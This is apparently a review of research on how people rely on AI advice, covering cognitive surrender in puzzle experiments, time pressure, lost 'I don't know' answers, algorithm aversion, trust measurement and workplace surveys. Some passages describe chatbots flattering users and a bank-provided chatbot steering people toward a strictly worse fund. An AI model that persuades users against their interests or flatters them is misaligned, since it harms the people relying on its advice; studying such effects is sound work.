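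Doctors sometimes rush their own checks of AI advice. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians judged an AI's diagnosis faster when it came with a "local" explanation, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. A local explanation highlights the part of the image that influenced the AI. With these explanations, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% when the AI was right and 23.6% when it was wrong.

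In an emergency, reading AI advice takes time the patient may not have. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an online experiment on treating traumatic injuries, in which 35 medical providers were more likely to decide correctly with AI information and recommendations than with no AI. However, it also identifies a trade-off between accuracy and time as a barrier to giving recommendations in such cases.

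An experiment without AI gives some idea of what clinicians lose when they don't have time to check. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) asked 109 people in Australia 16 clinical questions. One was whether a patient who had a heart attack two days earlier could start nicotine replacement therapy. Most participants were final-year medical students, and the rest were physicians and nurses. They first answered each question from their own knowledge, then spent up to 3, 6 or 9 minutes using a search engine for medical papers and answered again.

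Searching raised participants' accuracy from 36.1% to 64.7% when they said they had more than enough time, but only from 30.7% to 41.0% when they said they had too little. People who felt short of time corrected fewer of their wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones. A hurried check can therefore introduce errors as well as waste time, perhaps because people stop at the first paper that seems to contradict their answer.

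These figures probably overstate the value of extra time. The researchers assigned time limits at random, but they compared answers by how much time pressure people reported. Someone who can't find the answer to a hard question is likely to feel short of time and to get it wrong, whatever the limit. Physicians, nurses and students showed similar patterns, so professional experience may not have protected people from the effects of time pressure, but only 24 participants were practicing clinicians.

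The search engine made no recommendations, so participants had to find the evidence, read it and judge it. A doctor would have to do much the same to verify a chatbot's claim about a treatment. In an earlier study, clinicians took about six minutes on average to answer questions of this kind. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite a survey showing that the average primary care appointment lasts less than five minutes in 18 countries, which together have about half of the world's population.

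## Experiments with chatbots that give some wrong answers

A chatbot can give a doctor an answer in seconds, without her having to find or read any papers. People choose whether to ask a chatbot, and it answers in fluent sentences with reasons, whereas the aids that tag mammograms or screen luggage comment on every case, usually in a word or a color.

Reliance on a chatbot therefore has two steps, asking and following. If people consult the chatbot on about half of the questions and accept 80% of its wrong answers, they follow wrong advice on about 40% of the questions it would answer wrongly.

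The fluent prose may affect the second step. Human experts hedge and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts listeners to think twice. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the researcher Steven Shaw contrasts them with AI, which "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". UC Irvine (2025) similarly reported that answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT didn't automatically indicate how likely they were to be right. The effect of the reasons is harder to predict. Explanations reduced overreliance in the mazes, but they can also increase it, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

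### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured both whether people asked a chatbot and whether they followed its answers, in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

Participants solved seven puzzles from a test that psychologists use to see whether people think past their first impulse. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people give the tempting answer that the ball costs 10 cents. Simple addition shows that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

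Shaw and Nave built a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. It otherwise worked normally. Participants could ask it whatever they liked or ignore it, and they typed their own final answers.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had the chatbot. People with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong.

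The 79.8% figure makes the chatbot look more influential than it was, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. They cover all the puzzles, including those on which participants never opened the chatbot. Suppose participants solved 46% of those, the same share as people without AI. When they consulted a wrong chatbot, they overrode it 20% of the time, so they solved at most 20% of those puzzles. These two rates imply an overall accuracy of about 32%, close to the actual 31.5%.

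On this estimate, reading a wrong answer lowered people's accuracy from about 46% to 20%, so they lost more than half of the right answers they would otherwise have given. Similarly, doctors and students in the ear-infection experiment gave up 54% of their right answers after wrong advice. The true share lost on the puzzles could be lower if people mostly consulted the chatbot when they were stuck, because they would have had fewer right answers to lose.

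Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot. Their average accuracy was only about 5 percentage points higher. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

### Did a countdown make people surrender?

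In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot. Of these, 228 had a 30-second countdown on each puzzle, and the other 257 had no time limit. Everyone did one puzzle, at a random point, without the chatbot, which showed how the countdown affected people working alone. Shaw and Nave counted an answer as wrong if time ran out.

The last two rows of the table cover the 315 people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

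| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers, when consulted | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers, when consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users solved the puzzle, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users solved the puzzle, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

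Popular accounts of this experiment differ from its abstract. *Cognitive Surrender*, a post on a podcast's blog for software developers, says that "time pressure amplifies cognitive surrender" and that participants "deferred to AI more readily" under a deadline. The abstract says only that time pressure "shifted baseline performance" and did not eliminate the pattern from the first experiment.

The results support the abstract. Hurried people consulted the chatbot slightly less, followed its wrong answers about as often, and followed fewer of its right answers. Shaw and Nave found no statistically significant difference between the countdown's effects on how often people followed right and wrong answers (p = 0.102). If the difference was real, hurried people got worse at telling good advice from bad, as they seem to have done with the hotel reviews. But some may have run out of time, since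 they had 30 seconds to read the puzzle, put it to the chatbot, read the reply and type an answer.

The popular version comes from another analysis in the paper, in which Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and looked at cases where someone consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer. The person could follow the answer ("surrender"), reject it and solve the puzzle, or reject it and still get the puzzle wrong. Time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

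The published percentages imply that this large odds ratio mostly reflects fewer successful corrections, not a large increase in following. Without time pressure or incentives, people followed the wrong answer in about 76% of these cases, corrected it in 18% and failed to correct it in 6%. With the countdown, the figures were 80%, 6% and 14%. The odds ratio seems to compare only the first two outcomes, and the odds of following the error rather than correcting it rose from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1. Following itself rose by about 4 percentage points in this analysis but fell by about 2 in the experiment's own results, perhaps because the two treat unfinished answers differently.

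Orland (2026), in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, more accurately describes the change as a 12-point fall in people's tendency to correct the faulty AI. The countdown barely changed people's willingness to reject a wrong answer, but it made them much less likely to then find the right one.

Hurried people also stood to gain more from the chatbot's right answers and lose less from its wrong ones. When the chatbot was right, frequent users outscored people working without it by 33 percentage points with no time limit and by 39 points with the countdown. When it was wrong, they scored 27 points lower with no limit and 21 points lower with the countdown, because hurried people already got two thirds of the puzzles wrong on their own. These comparisons are less secure than those between the timed and untimed groups because people chose how often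 to use the chatbot.

### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each correct answer, plus entry into a $20 lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

People who received payment and feedback overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other group overrode 20.0%. They also followed more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%). Their signal-detection sensitivity, which measures how well they could tell wrong advice from right, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3.

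This is one of the clearest cases so far of people becoming more discriminating rather than just more or less reliant. The experiment doesn't show how they did it. They could have tested the chatbot's answer against the puzzle, or solved the puzzle first and compared answers. It also doesn't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because everyone who got one also got the other.

Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy considerably. People with payment and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles they faced without the chatbot, but 45.5% of those on which it was available and wrong. Their accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 12 in the group without payment or feedback. The drop was larger because motivated people solved more puzzles on their own, so there were more cases in which a wrong answer from the chatbot could replace a correct one.

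### Who follows the wrong answers

Shaw and Nave asked participants how much they trusted AI and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Participants also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Trust had the largest effect in the pooled results. With each additional standard deviation of trust, the odds that a person would follow a wrong answer rather than correct it were about four times as high. For example, if someone with average trust had a 60% chance of following a wrong answer, someone one standard deviation above average would have a chance of about 87%. The odds were roughly half as high with each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, and nearly two thirds lower with each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence.

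Trusting people followed more of the chatbot's advice in general. They also asked for it more often, so their accuracy depended more on whether the advice was right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found the same pattern in people who used a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, as in the hotel-review experiment, so those who accepted wrong answers without noticing may have reported more trust as a result. The order matters less for fluid intelligence, because a few minutes with a chatbot are unlikely to change someone's score. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who reported more trust switched to the AI's answer less often, so the link between trust and reliance may depend on the task.

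Shaw and Nave found no evidence that the countdown made trusting people especially vulnerable. Trust predicted asking the chatbot and following its advice about equally well with and without the countdown, and the interaction between trust and time pressure was not significant for either.

Susceptibility to persuasion may also matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled results from three experiments and found that people who scored higher on a scale of this trait were more often persuaded to accept an adviser's answer.

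### Cognitive surrender and automation bias

Shaw and Nave's explanation builds on the theory, which Daniel Kahneman made famous, that divides thinking into quick intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). They add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They call the tendency to "defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to it **cognitive surrender**. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, and keep control of the reasoning.

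They also distinguish surrender from automation bias, which they say concerns particular errors of omission and commission. A person who surrenders, they say, stops deliberating altogether and takes the AI's answer as her own.

This makes automation bias sound narrower than it is. The term already covers people who stop looking for evidence themselves, and *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes it as including reduced verification. Handing over responsibility is also familiar from Skitka's flight simulator, where students who felt relieved of responsibility tended to make more errors.

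The experiments can't distinguish surrender from offloading either. Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender when someone consults the chatbot and follows a wrong answer, which is an error of commission. That would include a participant who thought hard about the bat-and-ball puzzle, settled on 10 cents and asked the chatbot to confirm it. They count a case as offloading when someone rejects the wrong answer and solves the puzzle, even though that person delegated none of the reasoning.

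Shaw and Nave offer one test of whether people defer to the chatbot only because they think it is accurate. If so, feedback about its errors should weaken their deference. Feedback combined with payment weakened it, but people still followed the wrong answer in 57.9% of cases. However, they had few chances to learn. Each participant could use the chatbot on six puzzles, it was wrong on about three of those, and people consulted it about half the time. A typical participant therefore saw one or two wrong answers, too few to work out that the chatbot was wrong half the time.

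The concept of cognitive surrender is more useful when the AI's answer is right. Someone who copies a correct answer without thinking has made no error but may not have learned anything. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the concept to explain why generative AI, unlike calculators and search engines, reduced what students retained from math problems. Shaw and Nave's results on whether people catch wrong advice are what one would expect from automation bias, in a new setting where people have to ask for the advice first.

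### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

The experiments may make people's reliance on chatbots look worse than it is. Few people would keep using a chatbot that got half of its answers wrong, and current models solve puzzles like these easily. Participants are used to chatbots that are usually right, and their habits lead to mistakes when a researcher has secretly planted errors.

The first experiment's figures support this objection. The chatbot was wrong half the time, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it. If people used a less accurate chatbot in exactly the same way, it would need to be right on only 36% of the puzzles for them to do as well as people without one.

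With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people would solve about 69% of the puzzles. Someone who always asked and always accepted the answer would solve 95%. Most of that gap would come from underreliance, on puzzles where people never asked. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, also reports underreliance. In its two experiments, 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers of varying skill and confidence, and made less use of the advice than they could have.

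Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the puzzles cleanly demonstrate the phenomenon but are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". He defended the method, arguing that letting people decide whether, when and how to consult a live chatbot is different from showing them an AI's answer in a hypothetical scenario.

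The objection applies to how often people go wrong overall, and less to how they respond when a good chatbot makes a mistake. People might accept a larger share of a good chatbot's mistakes, because they have less reason to expect them. If a chatbot makes 5 mistakes in 100 answers and its users accept all of them, they end up with far fewer wrong answers than participants who accepted 40 mistakes out of 50, but they aren't any better at checking. A good model's mistakes may also come on harder questions, where a single addition won't reveal them.

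### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro let people decline to answer, and used an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, that was wrong almost every time. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People find such details hard to remember. Few texts mention them, so a model that has learned mainly from text tends to make up an answer.

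In the first experiment, 36% of responses from people without AI were "I don't know" or an equivalent, such as a blank, compared with 6% from people who could ask the AI. About one request in ten had failed for technical reasons, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers that the model had produced earlier. In the repeat, the rates were 44% for people without AI and 3% for people who could ask it.

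In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. In the second and third experiments in the table, every question came with a reminder of these terms.

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
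| Advice on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, no money at stake (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, money and reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice always shown, money and reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people answered correctly 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% of the time with it, averaged across experiments. The AI therefore not only filled gaps in people's knowledge but also replaced about two thirds of their would-be correct answers with wrong ones.

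Only one experiment measured confidence. Access to the AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake. Press coverage has sometimes combined results from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* lists a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% and a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%, as though all three results came from the same people. In the experiment that measured confidence, only 17% of responses without AI were "I don't know", possibly because asking people how sure they were encouraged them to guess.

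Marcoccia and colleagues had expected money to make people decline to answer more often, but to have less effect on those with AI. Where money did have an effect, the effect was modest and similar in both groups. With reminders on every question, "I don't know" answers rose by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. People with AI still answered 92% of the questions. By the payment rule, they lost about 6 cents per question on average and people without AI lost about half a cent, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

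Money did make people with AI more accurate. When they could choose whether to ask the AI, money made them ask less often. In the experiment with reminders, they asked about 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. But accuracy also doubled, from 7% to 14%, when the advice appeared automatically, so those participants must have rejected more of it. In the experiments with reminders, money didn't improve the accuracy of people without AI, so it probably didn't just make everyone try harder to remember the films. Some people apparently knew better than the AI but needed an incentive to reject its advice.

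Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the loss of "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know it was unreliable. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models in July 2026, the models often got five of the six right and failed only on the vehicle that a character drives in an Italian comedy. Someone who doesn't know an answer and has had good experiences with chatbots can reasonably ask one and repeat its answer. The participants had no cue that this AI was different, although with money at stake they might have wondered whether it would know film trivia.

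Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether people who rejected the advice had looked the answer up elsewhere. They note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the AI is usually right. If it does, most of the answers given instead will be correct, and people will have even less reason to notice the wrong ones.

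## Experiments comparing trusting and skeptical users

The people who answered the film questions had no particular reason to doubt their AI. Many other people distrust AI before they have seen any of its answers, but in some experiments they followed its advice about as closely as everyone else.

### Investors who preferred a human adviser

In three experiments with more than 1,250 people, the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, tested whether people who would rather not get advice from an AI use less of its advice. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), reports that most participants said beforehand that they would prefer a human financial adviser. Participants then made investments that could win or lose them real money. They studied the options, made a provisional decision, received a recommendation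 from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change the amount they had invested.

In Musso and Kappes's experiments, the AI's recommendations changed people's decisions about as much as the human adviser's did. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations.

A poster by Musso (2023), *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports figures for two experiments of this kind, probably the first two of the three. The first had 138 participants who played 32 rounds, and the second had 578 who played 26. Participants rated which adviser they preferred on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average in the first experiment was 56.8, a mild preference for humans. The average weight of advice was 0.43, which means people moved a little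 less than halfway toward the advice.

The poster reports no difference in advice-taking between the two advisers, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. If the 578 people in the larger experiment were split evenly between the advisers, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

People who strongly preferred either human or AI advisers gave more weight to advice from the kind they preferred. This can be consistent with the finding that low trust in AI made no difference, because the preference question asked people to compare two advisers, and someone who distrusts AI may distrust financial advisers just as much. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behavior better than their preference did.

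Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the specific recommendation they are given. Someone who worries that AI will take jobs has no particular reason to think its investment advice is wrong. In the checking model, that kind of distrust doesn't change p, the chance that the advice is right, so it shouldn't change whether the person checks.

Musso and Kappes didn't test whether the AI's advice was good, so their experiments don't establish Antipov's claim that the results cast doubt on the idea that skepticism about AI protects people from manipulation. Suppose half of the advice was good. A trusting person might give all of it a weight of 0.43, while a skeptic who checked it might give the good advice 0.63 and the bad advice 0.23. Both would average 0.43. The results suggest that distrustful people didn't reject all the advice, but they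 don't show whether those people checked it more.

### Judging the adviser and judging the advice

*People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports that people rated advisers on societal and personal problems as less competent when they knew the advisers were AI. The researchers found no evidence that people rated the advice itself any worse.

In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants didn't systematically favor the human answers. Antoniou distinguishes between two reasons people might avoid algorithms: they believe algorithms are less able, or they simply dislike choosing them. Only a belief that algorithms are less able gives someone a reason to check an answer.

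Conversely, high trust can have no visible effect on behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree). The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

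This is weak evidence that trust doesn't affect reliance, because neither kind of adviser had a detectable effect on donations. The average donation would also have stayed the same if the advisers persuaded some people to give more and others to give less.

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that people relied more on advice simply because they knew an AI had generated it. Participants made decisions under uncertainty, with money at stake. They followed the AI's advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, which often led to poor outcomes for them and unwanted effects on other people.

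The face-matching experiment showed that following advice against one's own judgment isn't always a mistake. Here it was overreliance because the outcomes were poor. Verification only improves a decision if people act on what they find. These participants followed the advice despite already having evidence against it, so a reminder to look at the evidence might not have helped them much.

The AI label may have had more influence here than in the investment experiments because Klingbeil and colleagues designed a task that didn't belong to any particular field. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes research in which people preferred human experts to AI for financial recommendations, and even more so for healthcare.

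### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists were getting conflicting results like these years before chatbots. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the experiments that made algorithm aversion well known. In several of them, people used application data to forecast how well business students had done, then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, often their own. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less willing to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human.

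Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments, ordinary people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. Researchers who were asked to predict the result expected algorithm aversion.

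The two sets of experiments differed in what people knew about the algorithm. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing its errors, while Logg's participants saw a label and a piece of advice, with no record of mistakes. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* argues that trust in AI rests mainly on judgments of its competence, reliability and predictability. If so, seeing a mistake weakens the judgments that trust depends on.

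One more mistake shouldn't damage a user's trust in an AI very much, though. If an AI has been right 19 times out of 20 and then makes another mistake, its record falls from 95% to about 90%. The user should now expect nearly twice as many errors as before, which is a good reason to check more of its answers but not to switch to a human forecaster who is right 70% of the time.

The experiments also differed in how people could use the advice. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one source of forecasts to determine their pay, but most of Logg's could move their own estimates part of the way toward the advice. Someone who considers an algorithm useful but imperfect might move 40% of the way toward its estimates and still refuse to stake a bonus on it. She would seem averse to algorithms in Dietvorst's design but appreciative of them in Logg's. *Robo-investment aversion* (2020) gave 705 people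 an all-or-nothing choice between real humans and a real algorithm for investment advice.

Logg and colleagues also found that algorithm appreciation was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and another person's. Some of the apparent preference for human judgment may therefore be a preference for one's own judgment. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

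When Musso and Kappes asked participants which adviser they would prefer, most favored the human, as in the aversion experiments. That preference mostly disappeared once the same participants had an adviser and could adjust their investments a little at a time. A hospital that surveys its radiologists about AI is also asking about preferences, so the answers may not predict what the radiologists do with a tag that is already on the screen.

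### When distrust costs accuracy

Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock, two of the researchers on the face-matching experiment with time limits, had earlier studied people's trust in facial recognition. They measured relative trust, which is how much a person trusts an automated system compared with themselves. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, people with high relative trust were more accurate with the system's help than people with low relative trust. Almost half of those who initially didn't trust the system to help them said afterwards that it had helped.

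The system was better at the task than most of its users, so distrust led them to reject good advice. Hua and colleagues cite another experiment in which people made mistakes even though they saw answers from a system that was right every time.

A short calculation shows when this kind of distrust helps and when it hurts. Suppose that a person can't tell good advice from bad, so that she is equally likely to switch to the AI's answer whenever they disagree, whoever is right. Then

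change in accuracy = switch rate × (AI's accuracy − her own accuracy)

The AI's accuracy minus the user's equals the share of cases that only the AI gets right, where switching to its answer helps, minus the share that only the user gets right, where switching hurts. Cases that both get right count equally toward both accuracies, so they cancel out.

In an invented example, a person working alone is right 70% of the time. When she disagrees with the AI, she switches to its answer 80% of the time if she trusts it and 30% of the time if she is skeptical.

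| | AI right 92% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70% | 70% |
| With the AI, trusting | 88% | 62% |
| With the AI, skeptical | 77% | 67% |

Skepticism leaves her 11 percentage points worse off with the strong AI and 5 points better off with the weak one, although she behaves the same way with both. She would do even better with the weak AI if she ignored it completely.

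For face matching with the 2-second limit, this formula predicts a gain of 0.49 × (92.3 − 62.8) = 14.5 percentage points. The actual gain was 14.8, so people gained almost nothing from choosing which disagreements to switch their answers on.

Skepticism can lead to better results when people are able to check the AI's answers. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, people who were skeptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall than people who favored automation. Reviewers who doubted a figure could compare it with the company's report and correct it. In face matching, by contrast, skeptical people usually replace the system's answer with a worse guess of their own.

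The people in these comparisons already differed in their attitudes, so something else about the skeptics, such as being more careful, could explain part of the results. To measure the effect of skepticism itself, researchers have to induce it in participants.

### Warnings, disclosures and early mistakes

The most direct warning is to tell people to ignore the advice. Hua and colleagues describe an early face-matching experiment that did this. A fictitious algorithm labeled 60% of the face pairs correctly and 20% incorrectly, and left the other 20% unresolved. Although participants were told to ignore the labels, they were still more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

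If people can't fully ignore advice even when told to, a milder warning is unlikely to remove its influence. One possible explanation is that advice shifts the starting point of a decision, as in the drift-diffusion model. Earlier decisions by human partners also influenced people's judgments in another experiment that Hua and colleagues cite, so the effect isn't specific to machines.

A more realistic kind of warning tells people that an adviser has something to gain. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. For example, the two funds could hold the same shares but charge different fees. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) reports that 3,700 people took part.

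The share of people choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. On these figures, the chatbot would have to promote the better fund about 60% of the time for people to do as well as they would without it. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also influenced people, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

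In one version, participants learned that a bank had provided the chatbot and had an interest in their choice. The chatbot's influence was just as strong, even though the disclosure gave people a specific reason to doubt the recommendation and they could have found the better fund by comparing the two. But the mention of a bank may also have made the chatbot seem more expert. *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a study of retirement investing in which people's use of AI advice depended on how much they trusted the firm behind it and how expert they thought it was. Disclosing the bank's interest could therefore have made people warier while the mention of a bank reassured them.

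The experiments described so far provide little evidence on whether stating an AI's error rate produces calibrated trust. Hua's participants knew how accurate the system was, and Skitka's students knew that their aid could make mistakes. Neither experiment had a group that didn't receive this information, so neither can show how much difference it made.

Dietvorst's experiments come closer to testing early failure, since the model's errors came before people decided whether to rely on it. But they measured which forecasts people bet on, not whether people became better at spotting the model's bad forecasts. Dratsch's mammogram experiment instead started with ten correct suggestions to build trust. Every radiologist saw the same ten, so the experiment can't show what effect an early mistake would have had.

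Researchers who test a warning need to report its effects on right and wrong advice separately. If a person who is right 70% of the time works with an AI that is right 92% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI can correct her in up to 28 of 100 cases and mislead her in up to 6. A general warning that lowers the rate at which she switches to the AI's answer from 80% to 50% prevents about 2 bad switches and about 8 good ones. Researchers who measured only her acceptance of wrong advice would find that it fell by more than a third and might call the warning a success, although she now gets more answers wrong.

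A warning like this reduces all switching equally, so the formula implies that it improves accuracy only if the AI is less accurate than the person. To help people whose AI is more accurate than they are, a warning has to specify which cases to doubt. For example, "This system often misses small tumors in dense tissue" gives a radiologist something to look for, unlike a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes."

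### How closely trust and reliance go together

The evidence is inconsistent on whether trust questionnaires can identify the people most likely to follow bad AI advice. More trusting people followed the AI more in Shaw and Nave's puzzles but less in the hotel-review experiment. Trust in AI made no difference in the investment experiment that measured it, and relative trust was associated with better results in face matching. In a talk listed in the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026), Teitelbaum and colleagues likewise described a "disconnect" between the trust people report and how they update their beliefs.

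Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the wording of the questions. "Do you trust AI?" could refer to the technology's effect on society, the companies that make it or the accuracy of its answers, and only accuracy bears directly on whether to accept a recommendation. The comparative measures are less ambiguous. Relative trust is the user's trust in the system compared with her trust in herself, and she has to decide which of the two to rely on. It also matches Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence.

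Noisy measurement also makes the link look weaker than it is. Statisticians describe a measure's reliability as the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences instead of chance. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of reliance measure)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and overreliance is 0.5. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the measure of overreliance 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.32. Many experiments would measure overreliance even less reliably, because they give each person only a few pieces of wrong advice. Hua's experiment gave each person six, and someone who accepted four of them might have accepted two with a different set of faces. A small study could easily find no significant correlation even when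 trust does influence overreliance.

Asking about trust only after the task, as in the hotel-review and puzzle experiments, can also distort the link between trust and reliance. Carragher and Hancock's finding is more convincing here because they also asked before people used the system. Their participants' answers changed with experience, which suggests that a single questionnaire filled in before someone starts using an AI will become a poorer guide over time.

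### Skepticism under time pressure

None of these experiments made some people skeptical and then varied how much time participants had. Two experiments described earlier come close. In van Rossum's thesis, time pressure weakened people's aversion to the less accurate AI's advice. Shaw and Nave measured people's existing trust and found no evidence that a countdown changed the effect of that trust.

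A full test would divide people into four groups, according to whether they have a reason to be skeptical and whether they have enough time, and give each person plenty of right and wrong advice. If skeptics catch errors by checking the evidence, a tight deadline should remove much of their advantage over trusting users. If they simply reject more advice, they can still do so in a hurry, but the answers they fall back on will be worse because they were rushed.

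Suppose haste lowers the accuracy of the person in the table from 70% to 60%, while her switch rates stay the same. According to the formula, her skepticism would then lower her final accuracy by 16 percentage points instead of 11 when the AI is right 92% of the time. When the AI is right 60% of the time, the 5 points she had gained from skepticism would disappear, because her own hurried answers would be no better than the AI's.

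## Surveys, usage records and accident reports

In the experiments, researchers knew which advice was wrong, usually because they had planted the errors. In ordinary work, nobody has a list of the AI's errors. Researchers can survey people about when they check an AI's answers and what stops them from checking, but people can't report errors they never noticed. Usage records show what people clicked, but not whether they read the screen first. Accident and incident reports describe failures in detail but leave out the occasions when the same habits did no harm.

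### Confidence and lack of time at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three tasks. For each task, they rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it and in their own, and said whether they had thought critically while using the AI. People reported thinking critically in 59% of the 936 tasks in the analysis. Critical thinking included checking answers, for example against a hospital's guidelines, as well as setting goals and rewording prompts.

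The odds that a person reported critical thinking halved with each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale. If one person had a 60% chance of reporting it, an otherwise similar person who was one point more confident in the AI would have a chance of about 43%. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in the person's own ability.

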